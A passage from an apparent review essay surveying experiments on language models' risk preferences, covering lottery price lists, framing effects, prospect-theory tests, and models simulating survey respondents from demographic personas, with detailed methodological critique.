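Without a description of a person to answer as, all three models were risk averse over gains and loss averse. Claude and Gemini gave small probabilities too much weight, as people do. GPT-4 Turbo gave them too little. At its average α of 1.18, a 5% chance counts as less than 3%. Jia and colleagues stress that no run of any model produced a σ below zero, although their formula allows it.

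The answer format makes that result less impressive. The prompt required a row number from 1 to 13 on the first two lists, so the model had to choose option A in row 1 of list 2, where both options have an expected value of 19.5. A risk-seeking respondent who weights probabilities accurately would prefer B in that row but could not give that answer. Only a model that also underweighted large probabilities could have been classified as risk seeking.

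A model can also easily produce human-looking values by accident. Row 7 is the middle of the permitted range, and a respondent who named it on both lists without reading them would get a σ of about 0.35 and an α of about 0.7. Those values are close to Claude's and not far from the human sample's. Readers therefore cannot tell from the published averages whether a model weighs the lotteries or tends to choose rows near the middle.

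The loss aversion estimates are also coarse. Claude 3 Opus's highest λ was 9.16, the midpoint of the range for the last permitted answer on list 3. At Claude's usual σ, that range runs from about 4.8 to 13.5. Claude's average λ of 6.3 supports the conclusion that it avoided losses on this list, but not that losses weighed six times as much as gains.

### What a description of a person changed

The second figure for each parameter comes from runs in which Jia and colleagues put a short description of a person before each list. They gave the person's age, sex, education, marital status and place of residence, and asked the model to consider how someone like that makes decisions. The averages changed a great deal. GPT-4 Turbo became much less risk averse, Gemini became more risk averse, and Claude's λ fell by more than half. Drawing the descriptions in real-world proportions instead of at random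 made no significant difference.

Adding a description of a person to the prompt had a much larger effect than changing the details of that description. Jia and colleagues regressed each parameter on the features in the description. Making the person female lowered GPT-4 Turbo's σ by 0.04, while adding any description had lowered it by 0.34. The direction of the gender effect is also odd, since the human studies they cite find either that women are more risk averse or that there is no difference. Of the 81 coefficients for these basic features, 12 were significant at the 5% level, nine of them for Claude. Chance alone would produce about four.

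In another round, the descriptions also covered sexual orientation, disability, race, religion and politics. Claude's σ rose by 0.04 to 0.06 when the person was described as homosexual, bisexual or asexual rather than heterosexual. A human study that Jia and colleagues cite found no such difference, and they suggest the model may have drawn on stereotypes. Claude also treated physically disabled people as more cautious, but the estimated effect was only 0.02, with a standard error of 0.01.

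### The bomb task and the form of the answer

A year later Wang, Yao and colleagues compared four models with human data on the bomb task, in which a player chooses how many of 100 boxes to collect. The models were GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Each gave 100 valid answers. GPT-4o and Llama were more risk averse than the human players. DeepSeek and Qwen mostly collected 50 boxes, the risk-neutral number, and were less risk averse than the human players.

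DeepSeek may have chosen 50 of the 100 boxes because it worked out the best number or because it tends to choose half. In a public goods game, where players decide how much of their money to put into a shared pot, it always contributed exactly half. A version of the box task could test which explanation is right by keeping 100 boxes but changing the best number, for instance by giving the player a starting sum that the bomb also destroys.

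Wang, Yao and colleagues then replaced the free choice of a number with a menu of 21 options. They tested four models on five decisions from the bomb task and three other games, and the menu significantly changed 11 of the 20 average choices. The possible payoffs and odds were the same apart from rounding, so much of what such experiments measure depends on how the model has to reply.

The format also affected how consistent the choices were. In a separate task, each model divided 100 points between two accounts over 25 rounds with changing exchange rates, and a coin toss decided which account would pay out. Economists score such choices with the critical cost efficiency index, which equals 1 if some utility function could explain every choice. GPT-4o and DeepSeek scored 1.000, higher than people did. Qwen scored 0.980 when it made the decisions one at a time, 0.902 when it chose from a menu,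 and 0.739 when it answered all 25 rounds at once. Llama's score fell in the same conditions. A risk coefficient fitted to such answers would describe the smaller models poorly, because no single utility function could explain all their choices.

### The same gamble in a boardroom, a stadium and a war

Prospect theory predicts that people avoid risk when they stand to gain and accept it when they stand to lose. Price lists for gains cannot test this prediction. *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025) tested it on GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4 (with and without extended reasoning). Each scenario offered three options: half a point for certain, a 50% chance of 1 point, or a 25% chance of 2 points. All three have an expected value of 0.5 points. One version described the points as gains, and the other described them as losses prevented or recovered. Each model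 answered each version 25 times and gave its reasons.

| Scenario | Safe option, gain version | Safe option, loss version |
|---|---|---|
| Championship game | 89% | 8% |
| Border dispute | 68% | 25% |
| Maritime crisis | 55% | 24% |
| Border dispute, in French | 40% | 25% |
| Business merger | 62% | 66% |
| Trade route | 82% | 88% |
| Career change | 42% | 87% |

Prospect theory predicts a higher figure in the gain column. The first four scenarios fit this prediction, the merger and the trade route show little difference, and the career change goes strongly the other way. Payne concludes that the theory often anticipates the models' choices, but that how it applies depends on the language of the scenario. Payne also writes in the abstract that military scenarios produced far larger effects than civilian ones. This is hard to reconcile with the results, where sport produced the largest effect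 by a wide margin. The effects in the military scenarios were more uniform in direction, and the models almost never escalated, choosing the riskiest option once in more than 700 decisions in English.

The championship result has a simpler explanation than prospect theory. The options had equal expected points but different chances of winning, and a model could respond to that difference without any special aversion to losses. In the gain version, the game is tied with two minutes left and a sure half-point lead is enough to win, so a coach who cares only about winning should take it. In the loss version, the team is 15 points behind, so saving half a point is worthless. GPT-4o's stated reason for gambling was that the cautious option was unlikely to change the outcome. The military options had a similar defect, because their points left out casualties, sanctions and the loss of allies. o3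 calculated that the options had equal expected values and then chose by weighing those consequences.

Payne also removed the stories and gave GPT-4o and o3 the same choice in mathematical notation. Of their 400 answers, 396 expressed indifference. When the models had to pick, they took the certain option every time, whether the notation represented gains or losses. Payne reads this as evidence that the bias comes from the language. But in the answers Payne quotes, o3 treats the value function as linear, which by definition implies indifference between these options. If the problem specified that function, indifference was the correct solution and isn't evidence of what o3 prefers.

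### Does prospect theory emerge, or do models know the answers?

Kahneman and Tversky asked two groups of people one question each. In the first question, the respondent has just received 1,000 and can take another 500 for certain or a 50% chance of another 1,000. In the second, the respondent has received 2,000 and must choose between a sure loss of 500 and a 50% chance of losing 1,000. Both questions offer the same final amounts, either 1,500 for certain or an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000. Most people who answered the first question took the sure amount, and most who answered the second gambled.

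In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave this problem and 15 others from the psychological literature to twelve models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, 100 times each. The models date from 2023 and 2024. Six problems were about preferences and ten were about beliefs, such as judging probabilities from evidence. The researchers classed each answer as rational, human-like or neither.

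| Model | Preference problems with mostly human-like answers (of 6) | Belief problems with mostly rational answers (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

Larger and newer models gave more human-like answers about preferences and more rational answers about beliefs. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one preference problem, the small Claude 3 Haiku to three, and the large Claude 3 Opus to four. Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may explain the trend in preferences, but they did not test this.

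The classification is stricter than the theory behind it. For the problem above, only a model that takes the sure amount both times counts as rational. A model that gambles both times is just as consistent, but is classed as "neither". Both options are equally good for a risk-neutral model, so it could produce any pattern, including the human one, by breaking ties based on the wording.

The more serious objection is contamination, meaning that a model may reproduce the human answer because its training data included the problem and the published result. Bini and colleagues deliberately kept the original questions, which makes the models easy to compare with people but also makes recall likely. Better recall in larger models could explain why their preference answers look more human. It could also explain why they did not copy the human errors on the belief problems, which come from the same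 literature. Textbooks give the correct probability for a belief problem and explain why people miss it. A preference problem has no correct choice, so textbooks report only which option most people chose.

In one attempt to remove the biases, Bini and colleagues gave the models a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings and told them to avoid these mistakes. On the three problems about prospect theory, rational answers fell by about 29 percentage points and human-like answers rose by about 20. Bini and colleagues blame information overload. However, a long set of instructions for calculating expected utility didn't help but didn't make the answers worse either. The summary's content therefore probably mattered as well as its length, and reminding a model of prospect theory seems to make it answer as the theory describes.

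Other results are harder to attribute to recall. Bini and colleagues also showed six models 1,000 charts of share prices and asked how much they would invest. In people, investment depends on which price movements attract attention. The larger models' investments followed a measure of this attention more closely than the smaller models', though for OpenAI's models one of the measure's two versions was not significant. No textbook gives the amount to invest after seeing a particular chart, and the price lists that Jia and colleagues used have no well-known correct row. GPT-4 Turbo's treatment of small probabilities was also the reverse of the published human pattern.

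Payne wrote new scenarios with a third option to rule out memorised answers, and argues that a model which had learned only "gamble when losing" would have gambled when losing in every scenario. This is a good argument against recall of particular problems, but a weaker one against the possibility that the model learned general patterns from text, such as that trailing teams take chances, diplomats negotiate and people in declining industries look for a safe job. Payne accepts something close to this, and calls it memorisation of language patterns that contain a model of the world.

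Whether prospect theory "emerges" in language models depends on how strictly the term is defined. Some models do reverse their choices between gains and losses in problems they cannot have seen. But prospect theory is a single rule about reference points, so it does not explain the choices of a model that follows it for a border dispute, departs from it for a merger and reverses it for a career change. A better test would keep the wording of a famous problem and change its numbers until prospect theory predicts the opposite choice. A model that was recalling the textbook would still give the original answer.

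### Reading a preference from the choice of one letter

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between two investment portfolios, without using famous problems or stories. Each portfolio was described by its expected return and the standard deviation of that return, a measure of how widely it varies. The models had to reply with one letter and could not reason first. They included GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and seven open models from Google, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba.

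A language model computes a score for every possible next token, or piece of text, and turns the scores into probabilities. For the open models Buchanan and Foster could read the scores of "A" and "B" directly. They treated the gap between them as a difference in utility, with the utility of a portfolio given by

V = μ − β(μ² + s²)

where μ is the expected return and s the standard deviation, both in percent. A positive β means risk aversion. They estimated β by regressing the score gap on the differences in μ and in μ² + s² over 680 pairs of portfolios. They showed each pair in both orders and averaged, to cancel any liking for a letter. For the closed models, which do not reveal all their scores, they asked repeatedly and fitted β to the choices.

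Every model came out risk averse, with β between 0.003 and 0.011. At a β of 6/(1,044 − 136), or about 0.0066, a portfolio with a 6% return and a 10% standard deviation is as good as one with a 12% return and a 30% standard deviation. Qwen 3 14B (0.003) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.005) would therefore favour the riskier portfolio, while GPT-4o (0.007) would narrowly favour the safer one and Ministral 3 8B (0.011) would favour it more clearly.

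Buchanan and Foster tested whether these choices could be called preferences. When one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower standard deviation, every model favoured it. Rankings of three portfolios were nearly always free of cycles, with Claude Haiku 4.5 the least consistent at 86%. The models did worse on two other tests. Given two identical portfolios, several models picked the same letter almost every time. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others changed the odds between those two, which it should not do. On an index where 1 means no change, scores ranged from 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.12 for Gemma 4, the latter corresponding to a shift in the odds by a factor of about 15.

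The models thus ranked clearly different portfolios in a stable order, but irrelevant details changed how strongly they preferred one to another. This matters most when two options are close, and β depends heavily on the point where a model becomes indifferent. Some of the caution may also come from the financial setting. Finance textbooks teach that investors should demand extra return for extra risk, so a model could show a positive β by following that rule even if it had never seen these pairs.

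### Why the results differ

| Study | Task | Form of answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Three price lists | A row number, no explanation | All three models risk averse |
| Wang, Yao and colleagues | Bomb task | Any number of boxes | Two models more cautious than people, two less |
| Payne | Three options of equal expected value | A choice with reasons | Depends on the scenario |
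| Bini and colleagues | Psychologists' original problems | A choice with an explanation and a confidence rating | Larger models closer to people |
| Buchanan and Foster | Pairs of portfolios | One letter | All twelve models risk averse |

Some of the disagreement arises because the tests differ in how much expected value the safe choice gives up. Payne's options all had the same expected value, as did the two in the Kahneman and Tversky problem, so the safe choice gave up none. o3's response described choosing the certain option as a natural way to break a tie. A model that chose safety only to break ties would look completely risk averse in Payne's abstract version and almost perfectly risk neutral on a price list, without any change in its preferences. Only the price lists, the bomb task and the portfolios measure how much expected value a model will give up for safety.

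Newer models respond to risk differently from older ones, but not in a consistent direction. Bini and colleagues found newer models more human-like on the classic problems. In Buchanan and Foster's results, Gemma 4 was less risk averse than the older and smaller Gemma 2, and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 was less risk averse than the 8-billion-parameter version. Other experiments, which used gambles with even odds, found newer models close to risk neutral. Because these groups of models differ in size and training as well as age, none of the comparisons isolates the effect of model generation.

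Payoffs also differed widely. Payne's safe option was worth half a point, while the largest prize was 850 in the price lists and 1,000 in the Kahneman and Tversky problem. Even in people, a coefficient measured at one scale may not hold at another, so for models it is safest to compare coefficients only within one experiment.

Visible reasoning should help a model most when calculation can settle the choice. In Bini and colleagues' data, answers to the preference problems were about 40 percentage points more likely to be rational when the model labelled them analytical, though the models supplied these labels themselves. In Payne's scenarios, working out the expected values had no significant relation to the size of the gain–loss effect. The expected values were equal, so the arithmetic could hardly have favoured either option. Jia and colleagues prevented visible reasoning, as did Buchanan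 and Foster, so their results describe models' quick answers. The same models might choose differently if they had room to calculate, as reasoning models normally do.

Jia and colleagues' σ, the number of boxes and Buchanan and Foster's β measure caution on different scales, and converting between them requires further assumptions. Fit also varies between models. For the open models, the quadratic formula accounted for 89% to 98% of the variation in the score gaps. For the closed models, Buchanan and Foster report a different measure of fit, which was 0.89 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and only 0.43 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet's β is still positive and statistically significant, because a large number of choices can produce a precise estimate even when the formula describes those choices badly. The midpoint method used to calculate σ makes a poor fit even harder to detect, because it converts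 switching rows into parameters without measuring fit.

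## Models asked to answer as people of a given age, income or country

In Jia and colleagues' experiments, adding a short description of a person changed the models' choices a great deal. This sensitivity makes it harder to measure the model itself, but other researchers depend on it because they want a model's answers to vary with the description as real people's answers do. The model could then stand in for some respondents in slow, costly surveys.

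### From a survey record to a simulated respondent

John Horton's *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) treats a model as a *Homo silicus*, by analogy with *Homo economicus*, the rational, self-interested person of economic theory. An economist can give it money, information and preferences, then see what it does in different scenarios. In the same year, Lisa Argyle and colleagues wrote the backgrounds of real participants in American political surveys into prompts for GPT-3 and checked whether the model's answers resembled the participants' own.

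Most persona studies of risk preference follow Argyle's method. The researcher takes a respondent's age, sex, education, income and place of residence from an existing survey and puts them into a template that begins with words such as "You are a". The survey question or lottery follows. The researcher then compares the model's answer with the respondent's, or compares group averages.

Such a comparison has four possible targets:

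- the mean, which is how cautious the simulated people are on average
- the spread, which is how much they differ from one another
- group differences, such as the gap between men and women or between two countries
- the individual, which is whether a simulated respondent gives the same answer as the real one.

A simulation can match a survey's real answers on one measure and fail on others. A model that gave the average answer for every respondent would match the mean but show no spread. Shuffling the real answers among respondents would preserve the mean and spread, but the differences between groups would disappear and individual answers would match only by chance.

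### The mean

*Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used lottery choices from earlier surveys in four cities. The Dhaka respondents were all male taxi drivers without a degree, while the other samples were more mixed. The models were GPT-4o and o1-mini, a small OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. Each prompt gave a respondent's age, gender, education, income and city, told the model to compare the options' expected values in light of that background, and asked for only the choice. The table shows the average CRRA coefficients. The researchers used Chinese prompts only for the two Chinese cities.

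| City | Respondents | People | GPT-4o, English | GPT-4o, Chinese | o1-mini, English | o1-mini, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 64 | 0.42 | 1.39 | – | 0.64 | – |
| Hong Kong | 997 | 0.77 | 1.62 | 1.65 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Dhaka | 101 | 0.31 | 0.83 | – | 0.80 | – |
| Nanjing | 145 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.23 | 0.25 |

Three of the nine Sydney questions show how large these gaps are. They offered the same coin toss between 0.5 and 20, with an expected value of 10.25, against a sure 8, 6 or 4 respectively. At the human average coefficient of 0.42, the toss is worth about 7.3, so a person would take the sure 8 but prefer the toss to 6 or 4. At o1-mini's 0.64, it is worth about 5.6, so a respondent would also take the sure 6. At GPT-4o's 1.39, it is worth only 1.7, so a respondent would take the sure amount in all three questions.

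Song, Liu and colleagues conclude that both models are more risk averse than people. With English prompts, this holds in seven of the eight comparisons, all except o1-mini in Hong Kong, where the real respondents were more cautious. The two models also gave nearly the same result for Dhaka. Song, Liu and colleagues attribute this to the similarity among the taxi drivers.

GPT-4o ranked the four cities in the same order as the human data, but this may not reflect anything it learned about the cities, because the lotteries also differed. Hong Kong had Sydney's questions with every amount multiplied by 100, Nanjing had Holt and Laury's list at its original payoffs, and Dhaka had a list of its own. GPT-4o might produce the same order with no city in the prompt. Giving all the personas the same lotteries would show whether naming the city affects the ranking.

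Chinese prompts increased the error in all four comparisons, although most of the original respondents in Hong Kong and Nanjing had answered in Chinese. Three of the increases were small, but GPT-4o's r for Nanjing rose from 0.36 to 0.95. On the Holt–Laury list, those values correspond to five and seven safe choices, and the human average of 0.13 corresponds to four. Song, Liu and colleagues suggest that training mostly on English text makes the models poor at interpreting cultural cues in Chinese. However, o1-mini's answers for the same Nanjing respondents hardly changed, so a Chinese prompt does not produce a large error in every model.

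Survey questions have produced the opposite error, with simulated respondents too willing to take risks. Lim, in *Is Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk-Averse?*, drew 5,000 respondents each from household surveys in the United States, Australia and Germany, and had GPT-4o mini answer ten times for each respondent. Respondents to the American and Australian surveys rate how much financial risk they take, from 1 (substantial risks for substantial returns) to 4 (none). Lim converted the German survey's 0-to-10 answers to the same scale. People averaged 3.33 and the model 2.98. The averages nearly agreed for Australia and differed most for Germany. The German comparison is also the least direct, because the survey question Lim quotes is about risk in general and the prompt was about investments.

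No single correction would fix both errors. The two studies differ in their models, respondents and tests, and even in people, lottery choices and self-ratings are only weakly related. Adjusting simulated answers would require human data from the same test, and therefore much of the survey that the simulation was meant to replace.

### The spread

In Lim's data the standard deviation was 0.77 for people and 0.72 for the model, which looks like a close match. But two errors offset each other. If y is an answer and x is everything in the respondent's record, the variance of the answers splits into two parts:

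Var(y) = Var(E[y | x]) + E[Var(y | x)]

Part of the variance in answers comes from differences between the average answers of people with different records, and the rest comes from differences among people with the same record. Lim regressed the answers on gender, age, income, education, employment, marriage, survey and year. These variables explained 23% of the variance in people's answers and 63% of the variance in the model's. From those percentages and the standard deviations, we can estimate both parts.

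| | People | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of all answers | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Variance explained by the record | 23% | 63% |
| Standard deviation between records | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Standard deviation among people with the same record | 0.68 | 0.44 |

Simulated people differ too much when their demographic profiles differ and too little when their profiles match. Real people of the same age, income and schooling still differ in upbringing, temperament and luck, none of which is in the prompt. To reproduce this variation, a model would have to give different answers to the same prompt, in the proportions found among real people.

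The four-point scale also understates how much less the simulated answers vary than the real ones. On the original German scale, where 0 means no willingness to take risks, the middle half of the answers ran from 0 to 5 for real people and from 4 to 6 for simulated ones. The standard deviation was 2.67 for the real answers and 1.68 for the simulated ones. The simulated answers varied less even though Lim had set the model's temperature, which controls how often it picks less probable words, to 1, the highest value tested and the one that gave the most varied answers.

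Song, Liu and colleagues plotted the distribution of r in each city. The simulated curves had a similar bell shape in every city, while the human curves varied and sometimes nearly had two peaks. These plots show less about spread than they appear to, because the statistical model makes r a linear function of age, gender, education and income. Two people who match on all four therefore get the same r, whatever they chose. Song, Liu and colleagues also removed some variety before the analysis by asking each model every question three times and keeping the majority answer, which turns a 70% chance of choosing the safe option into a 78% chance.

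Mixing several models would probably not restore the missing variety. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) compared people with more recent models on the same tasks and found that the models clustered in a narrow part of the human range.

### Differences between groups

Lim's regressions show how much each characteristic changes the answer on the four-point scale, with the others held constant. A positive figure means more risk aversion.

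| Characteristic | People | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Female | +0.22 | +0.13 |
| 40 years older | about +0.1 | about +0.2 |
| One more year of education | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| Employed | −0.11 | −0.37 |
| Married | −0.12 | −0.28 |

All five effects have the right sign, so a researcher could use the simulation to find out correctly whether older people report more caution than younger ones. The sizes are less reliable, since the model more than triples the effect of having a job. The model's gender gap in these regressions is smaller than the human one, although Lim writes that the model exaggerates women's risk aversion.

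A stereotype here is a group difference that is larger in the simulation than in people, or absent in people. How strongly a model stereotypes seems to depend on the question. Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, gave 400 personas to two small open models, Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, and asked for risk preference in three ways. For each persona, the models chose a label (risk loving, neutral or averse), divided $10 between shares and government bonds, and chose between lotteries and sure amounts. The last row of the table gives σ from prospect theory, which is negative for a respondent who is risk seeking over gains.

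| Measure | Llama, men | Llama, women | OLMo, men | OLMo, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classed as risk averse | 24.5% | 94.5% | 16% | 90% |
| Invested in shares, of $10 | $6.33 | $5.11 | $7.13 | $6.50 |
| σ from lottery choices | −0.22 | −0.22 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

When asked the direct question, the models put nearly all women in one category. The human difference is much smaller. In Lim's data, men and women with otherwise similar records differ by a little over a quarter of a standard deviation, so their answers overlap heavily. In the lottery task, the models' gender and age gaps both disappeared. Llama's choices also implied a loss aversion of about 0.5, so losses counted half as much as gains, whereas people usually give losses more weight.

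Liu, Yang and Tam suggest that the models cannot carry a persona through a complicated decision. Another possible explanation is that the prompt stated each lottery's expected value. A model that only compared each sure amount with that figure would come out almost exactly risk neutral, as OLMo did, whatever its persona. Removing the figure from the prompt would show whether the persona then made a difference.

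The personas were also fictional. Liu, Yang and Tam had another model, Qwen2.5 72B, write them by asking it what kind of person would ask certain financial questions. The descriptions include jobs, hobbies and politics, so some of the gender gap may come from differences in how Qwen described men and women. Because the personas aren't based on real people, the only check is whether the differences between them go in the direction that earlier research on people would predict.

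The conference version of the paper, by Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), introduces a Risk Disparity Score to measure whether a model's answers are as cautious or bold as its persona warrants. The models again did reasonably well on simple questions and worse on complex ones. Any such score needs a standard for how cautious each persona should be, but an invented person has no real answers to compare with the model's.

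The choice of standard matters even more when researchers use it for training. Both versions of the paper try Direct Preference Optimization, which makes a model more likely to give one answer than another. The first version chose which answer to reward using labels from the direct question, where the models had called at least 90% of women risk averse. Training on such labels teaches the model the stereotype that women are risk averse. The later version reports that the method improved the parameters related to losses.

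*Evaluating AI for Finance* (2025) had models score the investment risk appetite of user profiles, and the scores changed with country and gender even though neither should affect them. GPT-4o, for example, gave higher risk scores to Nigerian and Indonesian profiles. When a model is asked to simulate a person, that person's country may legitimately affect the answer, but only as much as risk appetite actually differs between countries.

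*Large Language Models as Synthetic Respondents for Economic Preferences* re-ran the Global Preferences Survey with models simulating about 70,000 of the original participants, across 74 countries and 42 languages. It used eight model set-ups, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each prompt described one participant and was in the local language, except in one set-up that used English throughout. The models answered the survey's questions on risk, patience, trust and three other preferences, with sums of money suited to each country.

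The simulated answers followed many of the human differences by age, gender and cognitive ability. They reproduced differences between countries less well, even though averaging over a thousand people removes individual noise and usually makes a match closer. Averaging also removes most of the differences between young and old or between men and women, since every country has plenty of each. This leaves the differences between countries, which the models had mostly failed to learn.

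The match was related to a country's economic development and digital infrastructure, but not to its population or number of internet users. The number of people who could have written training text therefore doesn't explain where the models fail. The study concludes that simulated respondents cannot replace representative surveys, though they may help researchers form hypotheses and find flaws in a questionnaire before people see it.

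González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja are more optimistic in *LLMs Can Model Non-WEIRD Populations*. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic.) They run classic behavioural experiments on "synthetic cultural agents", which they build to represent populations that economists find hard to reach. If anthropologists have already run the same experiments with a population, the agents' results could match that population's because the published results were in the training data.

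### The individual

*The Nature and Predictive Power of Preferences*, which reports the original Global Preferences Survey, found that preferences vary even more between individuals than between countries. A model that reproduced every country's average would therefore still predict any one person's preferences poorly.

The simulated version of that survey found a consistent but modest match between individuals and their simulated counterparts. Risk-taking was among the easier preferences to simulate. With every model, and within almost every country, participants who were more willing to take risks tended to have simulated counterparts who were also more willing. For trust, the relationship was positive in only about half the countries, as would be expected by chance.

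In Lim's data, the correlation between real and simulated answers was 0.36. A regression fitted to the human answers, using the basic details in the record, would reach about 0.48 (the square root of 0.23). The model therefore came fairly close to the best a linear formula could do with those details, without seeing any of the human answers in its prompt. Some of the correlation reflects differences between the three surveys, because real and simulated Americans both reported less risk aversion than the other respondents.

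Despite the correlation of 0.36, only 35% of the 1,988 simulated answers checked from the American survey were identical to the real respondent's. Answering 3 every time would have matched 39%. Yet across all three surveys, the model usually stated a confidence above 70%. Lim also tried larger models on about 100 answers each. GPT-4o matched 49%, Llama 3.3 70B 43% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 31%, but with so few answers, each figure could easily be off by ten points.

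Outside risk preference, *Simulating and Analysing Human Survey Responses with Large Language Models* (2025) reports similar success with household energy choices. The models beat random guessing but were not accurate enough for practical use, and large cloud-based models did not consistently outperform small local ones.

A newer model, GPT-5.4, has done better on a different kind of question. In an experiment summarised in Marginal Revolution's *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (2026), the model and a broadly representative sample of Americans read pairs of life stories and chose which life they would prefer for themselves. The stories in each pair differed in income, longevity and working conditions. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did.

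Predicting people's choices better than a randomly chosen person does is a real achievement, but a model can do it by knowing what most people prefer, without being able to tell one person from another. Suppose 70% of people prefer life A. Two people picked at random agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, while a predictor that always names the majority's choice is right 70% of the time. The life stories also did not test risk preference itself, so they don't show whether models of this generation simulate lottery choices better than GPT-4o did.

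### Models expect people to calculate

Some of these errors may come from wrong assumptions about how people choose. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked five models, all now superseded, to predict what a participant would choose in 9,831 choices between gambles. The proportion of people who picked each option was already known. They then measured how closely the predictions matched people's actual choices, and how closely they matched a rule of always taking the higher expected value.

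| Predictions, with step-by-step reasoning | Correlation with expected value | Correlation with people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.61 |

People's choices correlated with the expected-value rule at only 0.48, but the strongest models predicted choices as if participants almost always calculated correctly. Adding demographic profiles to the prompt did not change this. When Liu, Geng and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys, its predictions became less rational and closer to people's actual choices.

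Without step-by-step reasoning, the models' predictions did not closely match people's choices or expected value. GPT-4 Turbo's predictions were best described by a mixture of weighting the probabilities accurately and ignoring them.

Reasoning also made the spread of the models' answers less like people's. Models that reasoned gave the same answer to a gamble almost every time, so they predicted that nearly everyone or nearly no one would take it. If 60% of people take a gamble, a prediction of 100% gets the majority choice right but is off by 40 percentage points. For Llama 3 70B, reasoning raised the correlation with people's choices from 0.53 to 0.62, but it also raised the mean squared error from 0.11 to 0.16.

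This may explain why o1-mini came closer than GPT-4o to the human averages in Sydney and Nanjing. A model that reasons before answering would tend to choose the option with the higher expected value, which moves its r towards zero. Where people are only mildly risk averse, this brings an estimate that is too risk averse closer to the human average, even if the model has no information about them. In Hong Kong, where people were more risk averse, o1-mini's estimate of r was too low.

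People, like the models, assume that others choose more rationally than they do. In another experiment, Liu, Geng and colleagues had models infer a person's preferences from the options she chose. GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with those of human observers, because both treated the person as rational. A simulated respondent can therefore seem convincing to a human reader and still choose differently from real respondents, so its answers need to be compared with real data even when they look realistic.

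### Why a good simulation is not a measure of the model

If a future model hit all four targets, that would be strong evidence that it had learned how different kinds of people answer questions about risk. But it would not show how much risk the model takes without an assigned persona, just as an actuary's accurate predictions of how often nineteen-year-old men crash their cars do not show how the actuary drives.

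In Lim's study, the same model gave cautious answers when asked to answer as older people without a job and bolder answers as young people with a job. None of these answers is more the model's own than the others.

Errors that appear under every persona might reveal more about the model. GPT-4o was too cautious for all four cities, and it was also more cautious than people in Wang, Yao and colleagues' bomb task, where it had no persona. Its usual caution may carry over into every persona, or it may equally overestimate how cautious people are. Running the lotteries without a persona could help separate these explanations, but Song, Liu and colleagues report no such run.

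Liu, Geng and colleagues asked models both to predict a participant's choice and to say what "you" would choose. When GPT-4o used reasoning, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with expected value, and its own choices had a correlation of 0.90. Both tasks stated every payoff and probability, so the same arithmetic could have produced both sets of answers.

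## The same gamble with different wording, stakes and settings

If a model answers a lottery question by judgement rather than arithmetic, its answer may change with the wording, yet many lottery experiments try only one wording. Mikaelson and colleagues at the research organisation Rethink Priorities ran the broadest check so far. They measured stability by giving models one small gamble in dozens of forms, and consistency by changing the size of the payoffs, who would receive them, what the money could buy and the surrounding story.

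### A ladder of eleven choices

The basic prompt offers the model a choice between a sure amount and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. The sure amount varies from 5 to 15 tokens in steps of one, and the model gets each of these eleven choices 50 times. Mikaelson and colleagues fit a curve to the share of times the model picks each sure amount. The certainty equivalent is the amount at which the curve crosses 50%.

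The lottery's expected value is 10 tokens, but a risk-neutral model usually scores about 9.5. It gambles when the sure amount is 9 and takes the sure amount when it is 11. At 10 the options have equal expected value, so the score depends on how the model breaks the tie. If it always takes the sure amount, it switches between 9 and 10 and scores about 9.5. GPT-4o and o3 broke every tie this way when Payne made them choose. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), however, GPT-5.2 gambled in 28% of choices between options of equal expected value. A model that did so on the ladder would score closer to 10.

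A score of 9.5 is also consistent with slight risk aversion, because a model that values the lottery at 9.1 tokens gives the same eleven answers as one that values it at 9.9. The score therefore fits any CRRA coefficient from 0 to about 0.13, all of which Holt and Laury would also have labelled risk neutral.

### Rewording the question

Four of the changes concern how the model sees and answers the question. The model may reply with a letter, in free text or in a structured data format, and either option may come first. It may see all eleven sure amounts together or one at a time, and it may explain its reasoning or just give an answer.

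Another 37 structural variants rewrite the prompt without adding information. In some, "50% chance" becomes "5 in 10 times" or the options appear in a table. Others give the instructions in the tone of a drill sergeant, a storybook or a legal contract. The 31 semantic variants are the original prompt and 30 versions with one extra sentence. That sentence may mention that it is a Tuesday, that most people choose the certain amount, or that the user's poker group will see the answer.

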